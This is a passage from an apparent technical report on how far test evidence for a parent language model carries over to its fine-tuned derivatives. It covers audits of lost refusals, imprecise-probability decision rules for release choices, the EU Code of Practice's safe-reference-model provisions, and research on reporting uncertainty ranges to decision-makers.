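The simplest estimate of $c$ is the share of audited derivatives that were no worse than their parents. The table gives that share for four audits, with an exact 95% confidence interval calculated assuming the derivatives are independent. As an illustration, the last column applies the worst-case formula to both ends of each interval, using the running example's 0.1% bound on the parent, 5% doubt about that bound and no tests of the derivative.

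| Audit | No worse than parent | 95% interval for $c$ | Worst expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | 1 of 16 | 0.002 to 0.30 | 75% to 100% |
| *Safety Direction Adapter*, Llama group | 1 of 7 | 0.004 to 0.58 | 47% to 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 of 20 | 0.03 to 0.38 | 67% to 100% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 5 of 16 | 0.11 to 0.59 | 46% to 94% |

None of these intervals reaches the 0.9 used earlier in the running example. They do not support even 0.5 with any confidence, although Littlewood and colleagues considered that figure cautious for a bug fix.

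In an invented audit with a better result, 12 of 20 derivatives are no worse. The interval for $c$ is then 0.36 to 0.81, and the worst expected failure rate of an untested derivative is between 24% and 69%. This count is realistic. When Wang and colleagues applied a small add-on they had developed to restore refusals, 12 of their 20 models were no worse than the original parents on the same three-benchmark average, up from 3. A developer who always applies such a repair could reasonably use a higher $c$ than one who does not, but only for the kind of failure that the repair addresses.

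$c$ is the probability that one particular derivative is no worse, while the interval describes the long-run share of derivatives that are no worse. Someone who starts with no opinion about that share should put the chance for the next derivative at 13/22, or 0.59. Walley's model, with two imaginary audits, gives a range from 12/22 to 14/22, and the worst expected failure rate is then between 41% and 51%. Using the bottom of the 95% interval adds further caution, which the assessor should mention.

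A bigger audit narrows the interval but doesn't necessarily raise it. If 120 of 200 derivatives were no worse than their parents, the interval would be about 0.53 to 0.67. To show with 95% confidence that $c$ is at least 0.9, a developer would need to audit about 29 derivatives and find none worse than its parent.

Testing the derivative itself helps much more. After 100 clean tests, the worst expected failure rate in the invented audit falls to between 0.20% and 0.59%. The value of $c$ still matters a good deal for the probability that the derivative fails on more than 1% of tasks. The upper probability is 11% at one end of the interval and 47% at the other.

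These intervals are also too narrow, since derivatives of the same parent tend to resemble one another. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, all 12 derivatives of the three Qwen models got worse, and the only three derivatives that did not get worse came from the other two parents. If the outcome depends mostly on the parent, 20 derivatives of five parents may provide little more information than five independent cases. Similarly, the five runs with different seeds that Fraser and colleagues made for each combination show how variable a recipe is, but they do not count as five separate recipes.

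Random error in the measurements adds to the uncertainty. One of the Qwen models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested counts as worse because its rate rose from 6.80% to 7.03%, a difference of about four answers in 1,840. Suppose each verdict in an audit has a chance $e$ of being wrong, in either direction. The expected share of "no worse" verdicts is then

$$c\,(1-e)+(1-c)\,e=e+(1-2e)\,c$$

which pulls every result towards one half. With $e=0.2$, an observed share of 0.6 corresponds to a true share of 0.67, and the interval from 0.36 to 0.81 stretches to run from 0.27 all the way to 1. A requirement that the derivative be worse by some minimum amount would avoid counting trivial differences, but "no worse" would then mean "not much worse", and the worst-case formula would need a higher bound than the parent's.

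### Who chose the models?

Three of the four audits in the table come from papers that propose ways to repair lost safety. The researchers needed models that had lost some, so they had reason to pick training recipes that reliably cause a loss. *Safety Direction Adapter* explains how its models were chosen. An automatic judge scored the documentation of about 1,300 derivatives, and the researchers chose from the best-documented ones, aiming for variety. They deliberately included unsafe models, including one whose makers had tried to remove its refusals. A buyer considering an ordinary business application could fairly object that $c$ should be higher than this sample suggests.

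Selection can also work the other way. If a company tests its derivatives and releases only the good ones, its public record will be excellent. That record will be a fair guide to the company's next release if it keeps testing in the same way, but a poor guide to a derivative that hasn't yet been tested, which is when an assessor most needs $c$.

If nobody knows how the audited models were chosen, the possible range for the share of derivatives that are no worse than their parents is very wide. Suppose the invented audit covered 20 derivatives from a family of 200, and the assessor assumes nothing about the other 180. The share could be anywhere from 12/200 (6%), if all 180 are worse than their parents, to 192/200 (96%), if none is. Drawing the 20 at random from the full list would bring the interval back to roughly 36% to 81% without extra testing. A developer's full list has to include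 the versions it discarded.

### From adversarial benchmarks to rare failures

The parents in these audits typically fail on 5% to 40% of harmful requests. The parent in the running example passed 3,000 tasks drawn from ordinary use and probably fails on less than 0.1% of such tasks. The same model can have both failure rates because ordinary use contains few harmful requests.

The clinical assistant complied with 13.0% of HarmBench requests before fine-tuning and 42.5% afterwards. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in this way, the change adds about 0.003 percentage points to the failure rate in use, which hardly matters to a buyer whose limit is 0.1%. It may matter a great deal if each failure is serious, but then the buyer needs a separate, much lower limit for those failures. The parent's tests would be nearly useless for checking that lower limit, because 3,000 tasks from this profile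 have a 74% chance of containing no harmful requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, the same change raises the failure rate from 0.13% to 0.43%, which puts the derivative clearly over the 0.1% limit.

If an assessor uses a drift range from the audits for failures that don't involve harmful requests, such as a wrong figure in a summary, the result depends heavily on the scale used to express the drift. The next table applies four of the larger measured changes to a parent that fails on 0.1% of tasks, expressing each change first as a difference in percentage points, then as a ratio of failure rates, and finally as a ratio of the odds of failure.

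| Measured change | Same points added | Same ratio of rates | Same ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% to 17.9% (Tiny Aya, Korean) | 12.8% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| 13.0% to 42.5% (clinical assistant) | 29.6% | 0.33% | 0.49% |
| 28.6% to 53.3% (largest rise found by Wang and colleagues) | 24.8% | 0.19% | 0.28% |
| 21.9% to 86.4% (largest fall in refusals found by Seth and colleagues) | 64.6% | 0.39% | 2.2% |

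In the third row, the same measurement predicts a failure rate of 24.8% if the change is added in percentage points, or less than 0.3% if it is applied as a ratio. Adding points gives a bound too loose to be useful to most buyers. Ratios give a much lower figure, but high starting rates limit how large they can be. A parent that fails on 21.9% of requests can get at most 4.6 times worse, because no model can fail on more than 100%, whereas a parent that fails on 0.1% of tasks could get a thousand times worse. A ratio from one of these benchmarks therefore can't serve as an upper limit for a rare failure. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, and a density-ratio bound on the outputs would limit them, but none of these audits shows that the odds of rare and common failures change by similar factors.

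Direct measurement would settle how much the rates of rare failures drift, but it requires many prompts. An auditor needs about 440 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 40%, using a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% equally reliably takes about 18,500 prompts per model. An audit of 20 derivatives would then need about 370,000 tests, in addition to those for the parents.

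## Choosing an action when the failure rate is a range

The usual advice is to choose the action with the highest expected value when the expected failure rate is a single number. If the rate is a range, the action with the highest expected value can differ between members of the credal set, so the decision-maker needs a further rule.

In the running example, the parent has passed 3,000 tests and the derivative 100, all without a failure. If the discount factor for the parent's tests can be anything from 0 to 1, the derivative's expected failure rate, $p$, lies between 0.03% and 0.98%. Suppose full release gains 1 unit per task and loses 200 per failure. Limited release covers only 40% of the tasks, but people check the answers, which halves the loss from each failure.

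| Action | Expected value | At 0.03% | At 0.98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $1-200p$ | 0.94 | −0.96 |
| Limited release | $0.4-40p$ | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best when the failure rate is below 0.375%, limited release when it is between 0.375% and 1%, and withholding when it is above 1%. The calculation assumes that the choice of action does not affect the failure rate. That assumption would be wrong if the limited release went to customers with unusually easy work.

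### Four decision rules

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases. Four of them matter here:

- *Gamma-maximin* chooses the action whose worst expected value is highest. (Gamma is a traditional symbol for the set of priors.)
- *Interval dominance* excludes an action if its best expected value is below the worst expected value of some other action.
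- *Maximality*, which Troffaes takes from Walley, excludes an action if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, which goes back to Good and Levi, keeps an action only if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all.

Gamma-maximin selects limited release because its worst-case expected value, 0.008, is higher than the other two options' values of 0 and −0.96. The other three rules exclude withholding, since limited release has a higher expected value across the whole range of failure rates, but they allow either kind of release.

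These three rules agree only because the example has so few actions. We now add a medium release worth $0.6-100p$ and a filtered release worth $0.7-170p$. The filter is weak, reducing the benefit of each task by 0.3 units and preventing 15% of the harm.

| Action | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Limited release | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
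| Medium release | Keeps | Keeps | Excludes |
| Filtered release | Keeps | Excludes | Excludes |
| Withholding | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |

Full release beats filtered release at every failure rate in the range. Interval dominance can't show this because it compares the best case for one action with the worst case for another, and those cases assume different failure rates. Maximality does not rule out medium release because no single alternative beats it at every rate in the range. But medium release is never the best choice, because full release beats it below 0.4% and limited release beats it above 0.33%.

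Troffaes proves that every E-admissible action is maximal and every maximal action survives interval dominance, so this nesting always holds. A gamma-maximin action is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. Troffaes's example is a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin selects a guaranteed payment of 2.35, although for every chance of heads in that range, at least one available bet has an expected value of 2.4 or more.

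### Too cautious, or too indecisive?

Critics of gamma-maximin object that it considers only the worst case. Here, following it means giving up a possible 0.94 to secure 0.008. Small changes in the worst case can also change its choice. If the derivative had passed 97 tests instead of 100, the top of the range would be 1.01%, and the rule would select withholding. Troffaes adds that it usually selects a single action even under complete ignorance, so the choice alone does not show how little the assessor knew. Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against using the rule for sequences of decisions. The buyer who would pay to avoid a free test of the parent is an example of the problems it can cause.

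A defender of the rule can reply that some decision-makers care mainly about the worst case, for example because they would be liable for the harm or could not undo it. Troffaes accepts the rule for people who want only the most pessimistic solution. The reply is weaker if the assessor has already been cautious in setting the loss from a failure or choosing the priors, because the rule then adds further caution that perhaps nobody intended.

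The other three rules have the opposite problem, since a manager who asks whether to release a model fully may learn only that the evidence permits it. That answer can be accurate, and the assessor can calculate what would settle the matter. If the assessor can justify a discount factor of at least 0.055, so that the parent's 3,000 tests count as at least 165 tests of the derivative, the top of the range falls just below 0.375%. Full release is then the only action left under maximality and E-admissibility, and it is also the choice under gamma-maximin. Under interval dominance, the factor must be about 0.075 before full release is the only action left.

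If the decision can't wait, the assessor can first find the E-admissible actions and then choose the one with the best worst case. In this example the result is again limited release, but this procedure can never select an action that is suboptimal under every prior in the set. The final choice still depends on the worst case, so the procedure will not satisfy anyone who rejects gamma-maximin altogether.

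### Testing before deciding

The assessor can also postpone the decision and test the derivative further. Another 165 tests without a failure would bring its total to 265 and lower the top of the range to 1/267, or 0.3745%, even if the parent's record is given no weight. The next table shows what gamma-maximin would select after each result.

| Failures in the next 165 tests | Range for the expected failure rate | Gamma-maximin choice |
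|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% to 0.37% | Full release |
| 1 | 0.06% to 0.75% | Limited release |
| 2 | 0.09% to 1.12% | Withholding |

More than two failures would also lead to withholding. The chance of no failures in the 165 tests is 38% if the parent's record is given no weight and 95% if it is given full weight.

This plan has a worst expected value of 0.12 before any deduction for the tests and the delay, compared with 0.008 for immediate limited release. Gamma-maximin therefore favours testing unless that deduction exceeds about 0.11 units per task. The plan is also better than immediate limited release by at least 0.07 at every discount factor. Immediate full release is harder to rule out because it is worth 0.03 more than testing first if the parent's record counts in full. In that case, a good derivative may fail a test by chance and end up with a limited release it did not need.

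Some organizations will want a criterion that uses neither a prior nor the parent's record. Full release breaks even at a failure rate of 0.5%, so they could require 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. This takes 598 tests of the derivative without a failure, since $0.995^{598}$ is just under 0.05. The other plan needed fewer than half as many tests, 265, because it relied on the expected failure rate instead of a 95% bound.

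The stricter criterion would also reject many good models. A derivative that fails on 0.1% of tasks has only a 55% chance of passing 598 tests in a row. If the organization decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs 947 tests, and the same derivative's chance of passing rises to about 76%.

### Inherited evidence under the EU Code of Practice

Under IEC 61508, a changed system gets no credit for its predecessor's record. The European Union's rules for the most advanced AI models allow some. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, prepared by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. The Code's signatories include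 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Appendix 2 of that *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a provider rely on an earlier model, called a *safe reference model*. The earlier model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result reported to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The provider must also know enough about the earlier model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

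A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

- Risk scenarios: the provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Benchmarks: on light-weight tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
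- Known differences: the provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

A provider that meets these conditions does not have to commission independent external evaluations for that risk or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. A model could therefore stay in use for months based on a comparison that no longer holds.

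*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for those two. Inheriting evidence this way is sensible when the danger comes mainly from capability, because the smaller models can do less.

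A fine-tuned derivative is a harder case. In the Code's model comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a provider cannot assume that a comparison made for one version covers another. The known-differences condition is the closest to a no-worse claim, since it concerns whether risk has increased relative to an earlier model, but it does not require the provider to state a probability that the new model is no worse. A provider that knows of no harmful difference may have looked carefully or hardly at all, and the no-worse confidence $c$ would be very different in the two cases.

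The benchmark condition compares capabilities rather than failure rates, so it could miss a loss of refusals like the one in Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant, even though it looks more precise. The known-differences condition would cover such a loss if the provider knew about it. Several audits have found that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, so a provider would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable.

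### A safety margin without a number

The Appendix tells providers to allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". It applies this margin to the benchmark and known-differences conditions, and to the provider's knowledge of the reference model, but gives no number for the margin and no method for setting it.

Suppose the reference model and a derivative each answer 40% of 200 questions about dangerous biology correctly. If the two results are independent and we start with no opinion about either model, there is a 50% chance that the derivative's true score is higher than the reference model's. To be 95% confident that it isn't higher, we would need the derivative to score about 8 percentage points lower than the reference model on the test. With 2,000 questions, a gap of about 2.5 points would be enough.

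Unlike a safety margin, the "negligible margin of error" in the benchmark condition lets a new model score slightly higher than the reference. Some allowance is necessary, because without it an exact copy of the reference model would have less than a 1% chance of scoring no higher than the reference on every one of ten independent benchmarks. A derivative as capable as its parent cannot reliably meet a strict safety margin either, so a strict reading would limit the exemption mostly to models clearly weaker than the reference.

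METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers template wording for developers who want to follow the Code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, stresses that the template is not necessarily its idea of a good framework. The template adds differences in architecture and deployment to the known-differences condition, so the condition also covers a change in operational profile. It permits lighter evaluation and less external evaluation and monitoring for similar models, but requires developers to keep watching for unexpected behaviour and to document the reasons for each decision. It gives no figure for the margin either, and refers only to a general list of uncertainties, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

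The decision rules suggest that an exemption from further testing is easiest to defend when the same action is best under every distribution in the credal set and no plausible test result would change that choice. The derivative in the running example does not qualify, because the choice between full and limited release depends on whether the discount factor is above or below 0.055.

The Code remained voluntary in late 2026, but regulators could enforce the legal duties behind it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,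 concludes from these requests that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

It is less clear how much scrutiny the margins will get. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. The Code partly answers this objection by requiring signatories to record their key decisions on risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. The public has no right to see these records, and may not even see a summary of the report for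 a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

The provisions also leave out most derivatives. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations. A company that fine-tunes a small open model for customer support will usually have to choose its own margin.

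## Reporting ranges to decision-makers

The person who calculates a range often isn't the one who decides whether to release the model. An assessor may worry that a manager who sees "0.03% to 0.98%" will trust the work less, or will ignore the range and ask for one number. Psychologists have tested both worries, mostly on members of the public and with statistics about unemployment, migration or disease.

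### The effect of a range on trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. Participants read a statistic alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the pooled effects from the four online experiments in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

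| Compared with the statistic alone | Numerical range | Sentence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did, although it gave readers less information. On the BBC website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

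Including a central figure with a range seems to help maintain trust. In the third experiment, participants trusted a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as 116,000 alone, but the same range without the central figure lowered trust in the number by about 0.36 standard deviations. This is awkward for credal sets, which often have no natural central figure.

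Later work mostly agrees. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Showing a range of 10% to 34% alongside a hospitalization rate of 17% lowered the number's trustworthiness rating by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced it. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of those studies used fictitious communicators, so they provide little evidence about a manager's trust in an assessor they deal with every month.

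How the assessor explains the range may matter slightly. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge had a small positive effect on credibility (0.09 standard deviations) and reporting a lack of consensus had a small negative one (−0.12). So comparing a credal set to a committee whose members disagree may be a poor way to present a result, though it is useful for teaching.

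A range can also protect the assessor if things go wrong. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, asked people to judge mock intelligence forecasts in hindsight. Participants tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, when the forecast had given a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result from Batteux and colleagues. When people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said, they lost less trust if the representative had acknowledged uncertainty in the original message.

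### What readers take from a range

Readers may trust a range without understanding it. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of an unemployment range and found no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Kerr and colleagues showed some of their 2,309 British participants a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, and showed others the same forecast with its range, 371 to 1,081. The two groups thought the forecast was about equally uncertain. People who rarely see such figures can't easily tell whether a range is wide, so an assessor has to explain what the width means for the decision.

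Readers also differ about which part of a range is most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people who were better with numbers were more likely to imagine a bell curve, with the middle most likely. Adding a best estimate encouraged this interpretation. A bell curve is reasonable for many forecasts but wrong for a range over priors, because a credal set does not make any of its members more probable than the others. A central figure helps to preserve trust, but it can therefore mislead, and numerate managers may be especially prone to the mistake.

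Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in *Seeing What You Want to See* that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they thought likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A product manager who wants to launch and a lawyer who wants to wait could presumably each find support in a range of "0.03% to 0.98%".

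Replacing the numbers with words makes matters worse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities from 66% to 100%. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how these people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The European Food Safety Authority has adapted the same scale, and its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that showing people the conversion table helped only slightly. Such scales are also too coarse for failure rates. The IPCC's lowest step covers 0 to 1%, so 0.03% and 0.98% would get the same label.

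Officials do not necessarily read forecasts better than the public does. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers at the Paris climate conference for *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*. Each gave probabilities for four bands of warming by 2100, saw a summary of climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path, and then gave probabilities for that path. Only 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers at all. On average, the final answers stayed closer to the policymakers' original opinions than to the forecasts, though some policymakers may have doubted the emissions path rather than the models.

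The policymakers moved closer to the forecasts when the chart showed every model's result as a dot, as well as the overall range. The dots made no difference to a comparison group of 140 business students, so this may not work for every audience. An assessor can easily do something similar by listing the failure rate for several discount factors instead of giving only the lowest and highest.

### Should decision-makers get a single number?

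The economist Charles Manski has long argued against "incredible certitude", his term for reporting exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. One example in Manski (2018), *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, is the US Congressional Budget Office's prediction that the 2010 health-care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no measure of uncertainty, although nobody could be sure how employers, insurers and patients would respond. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes.

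Manski argues that policymakers who mistake a fragile estimate for a fact will see no reason to pay for better evidence or to hedge against being wrong. He also expects wider agreement on conclusions that need only weak assumptions. Researchers should therefore start with what they can conclude from the data under weak, credible assumptions, then add stronger ones to see how much more precise the conclusions become.

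Manski criticizes two practices that can tempt developers of derivatives. The first, "wishful extrapolation," relies on untenable assumptions. A developer would do this by counting every parent test in full with no evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless. In the second, researchers sometimes replace the quantity people care about with one that is easier to estimate. A developer would do this by putting the parent's 0.1% bound in the derivative's documentation.

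Many economists object to reporting ranges. Jerry Hausman told Manski at a conference in 1988 that clients need a point and cannot be given a bound. Others say that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but Manski finds little evidence that this is true in general. A better defence of reporting a single number is that it simplifies decisions and helps groups to coordinate. Manski accepts that this may justify the practice in limited contexts, but points out that decisions will suffer if the number is wrong.

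Decision-makers may also never see the range. The US National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) found that the Environmental Protection Agency often put its uncertainty analyses in appendices and did not always include the ranges in its summaries.

Uncertainty can also become an excuse for inaction. According to another National Academies publication, the tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. An honest range can discourage action too. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States in which people were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 if they saw a margin of error for the benefit. It is logical to respond this way to weaker evidence, but an easy precaution can be worthwhile even when its benefit is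 uncertain.

These objections are stronger against a range on its own than against one that comes with an explanation of how it affects the decision.

### A report on the running example

The following example report is for a buyer who must choose between full release and withholding. As in the earlier release example, full release breaks even at a failure rate of 0.5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
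| Model tested | The fine-tuned derivative, version 1.0, with the system instructions and sampling settings it will have in use |
| Tests of this model | 100 new tasks drawn at random from the customer's expected work, each in a fresh session; no failures |
| Tests of its parent | 3,000 tasks drawn from the same kind of work; no failures |
| Expected failure rate without the parent's tests | 0.98%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.9% |
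| Expected failure rate with the parent's tests | 0.03% if each parent test counts fully, 0.06% if it counts as half a derivative test, 0.25% at a tenth and 0.76% at a hundredth. The full range is 0.03% to 0.98%, and its middle is not more likely than its ends. |
| Assumption linking the models | Each parent test counts as some fraction of a derivative test, from 0 to 1. The developer has no measurements from similar fine-tunes that would narrow this. |
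| Starting assumption | Before any tests, every failure rate was equally likely. |
| Tipping point | The expected failure rate is below 0.5% only if each parent test counts for more than about 3.3% of a derivative test. |
| What would narrow the range | Another 99 derivative tests without a failure would bring the whole range below 0.5%. Failure rates from similar fine-tunes and their parents could justify a minimum fraction. More clean parent tests would only lower the bottom of the range. |

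The derivative's own evidence comes before the parent's, so a reader can see what the extra assumption adds. The 0.98% also serves as a central figure of sorts, but it comes from a stated assumption rather than the midpoint of the range. A reader who rejects the starting assumption could use Walley's model instead.

The proposed 99 tests are a reasonable next step but might not be conclusive. The chance of passing them all is 51% if the parent's tests are given no weight and 97% if they are given full weight. One failure would return the top of the range to about 1%.

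### The tipping point

*Tipping-point analysis* asks how far an assumption would have to change before the decision changed. With a discount factor of $a$, the derivative's expected failure rate is $1/(102+3000a)$. Setting this equal to the buyer's limit gives

$$\frac{1}{102+3000a}=0.005\quad\Rightarrow\quad a=\frac{98}{3000}\approx 0.033$$

So the parent's 3,000 tests must be worth more than 98 tests of the derivative, or roughly one for every 31.

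The tipping point is often easier to judge than a whole credal set. To defend the set, an assessor has to justify both ends, which people can argue about indefinitely. To use the tipping point, they only have to judge whether the discount factor is above or below 3.3%. Suppose one reviewer prefers a factor of 0.1 and another 0.8. Their expected failure rates are 0.25% and 0.04%, a sixfold difference, but both would release the model. A third reviewer who thinks the fine-tuning made the parent's record worthless would not, and all three would know that they disagree about whether the factor is above 3.3%.

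The report has to include the buyer's criterion because the tipping point depends on it. The tipping point was 5.5% when limited release was also an option. If the buyer wants a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.5%, the factor must be at least 17%.

The tipping point also depends on how the assessor assumes the two models are related. The next table gives tipping points under three such assumptions, all after the same 100 clean derivative tests. The last two rows use the worst case.

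| Assumption about the link | The expected failure rate is below 0.5% if |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | Each parent test counts for more than 3.3% of a derivative test |
| Contamination by any distribution | The probability that the parent's record does not apply is below 67% |
| No-worse confidence, with the parent's 0.1% bound and 5% doubt about it | The confidence is above 43% |

A developer could probably defend the second condition. The recipe whose ten derivatives were all acceptable, for example, left a doubt of only about 8%. The third condition is harder to meet, since more than two thirds of the derivatives in each of the four audits were worse than their parents. That share could be lower for ordinary work than for harmful requests, but the developer would need evidence of that.

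The third condition is stricter partly because a derivative counts as "worse" after even a tiny deterioration, and the worst-case calculation then allows for a much larger one. A developer whose past derivatives changed only slightly should therefore measure the size of those changes instead of only counting how many derivatives got worse.

### Two bad reports of the same result

The first bad report consists of one line, "Estimated failure rate: 0.51%," which is the midpoint of 0.03% and 0.98%. A buyer with a limit of 0.5% would reject the model, probably without realizing that the figure depends on the parent's tests. This midpoint is equivalent to a discount factor of 3.2%, which nobody chose or defended. Using the midpoint of the discount factors instead, 50%, gives an expected failure rate of 0.06%, and the same buyer would release the model.

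The second bad report gives the failure rate as 0–100%. One hundred clean tests cannot strictly rule out any failure rate below 100%, but the buyer cannot learn from this range that a model that fails on 10% of tasks has only about one chance in 38,000 of passing them all, or that 99 more tests might be enough to justify release. Because the range admits every possible prior, it also never narrows with more testing, so a manager who wants to withhold the model can always cite it.
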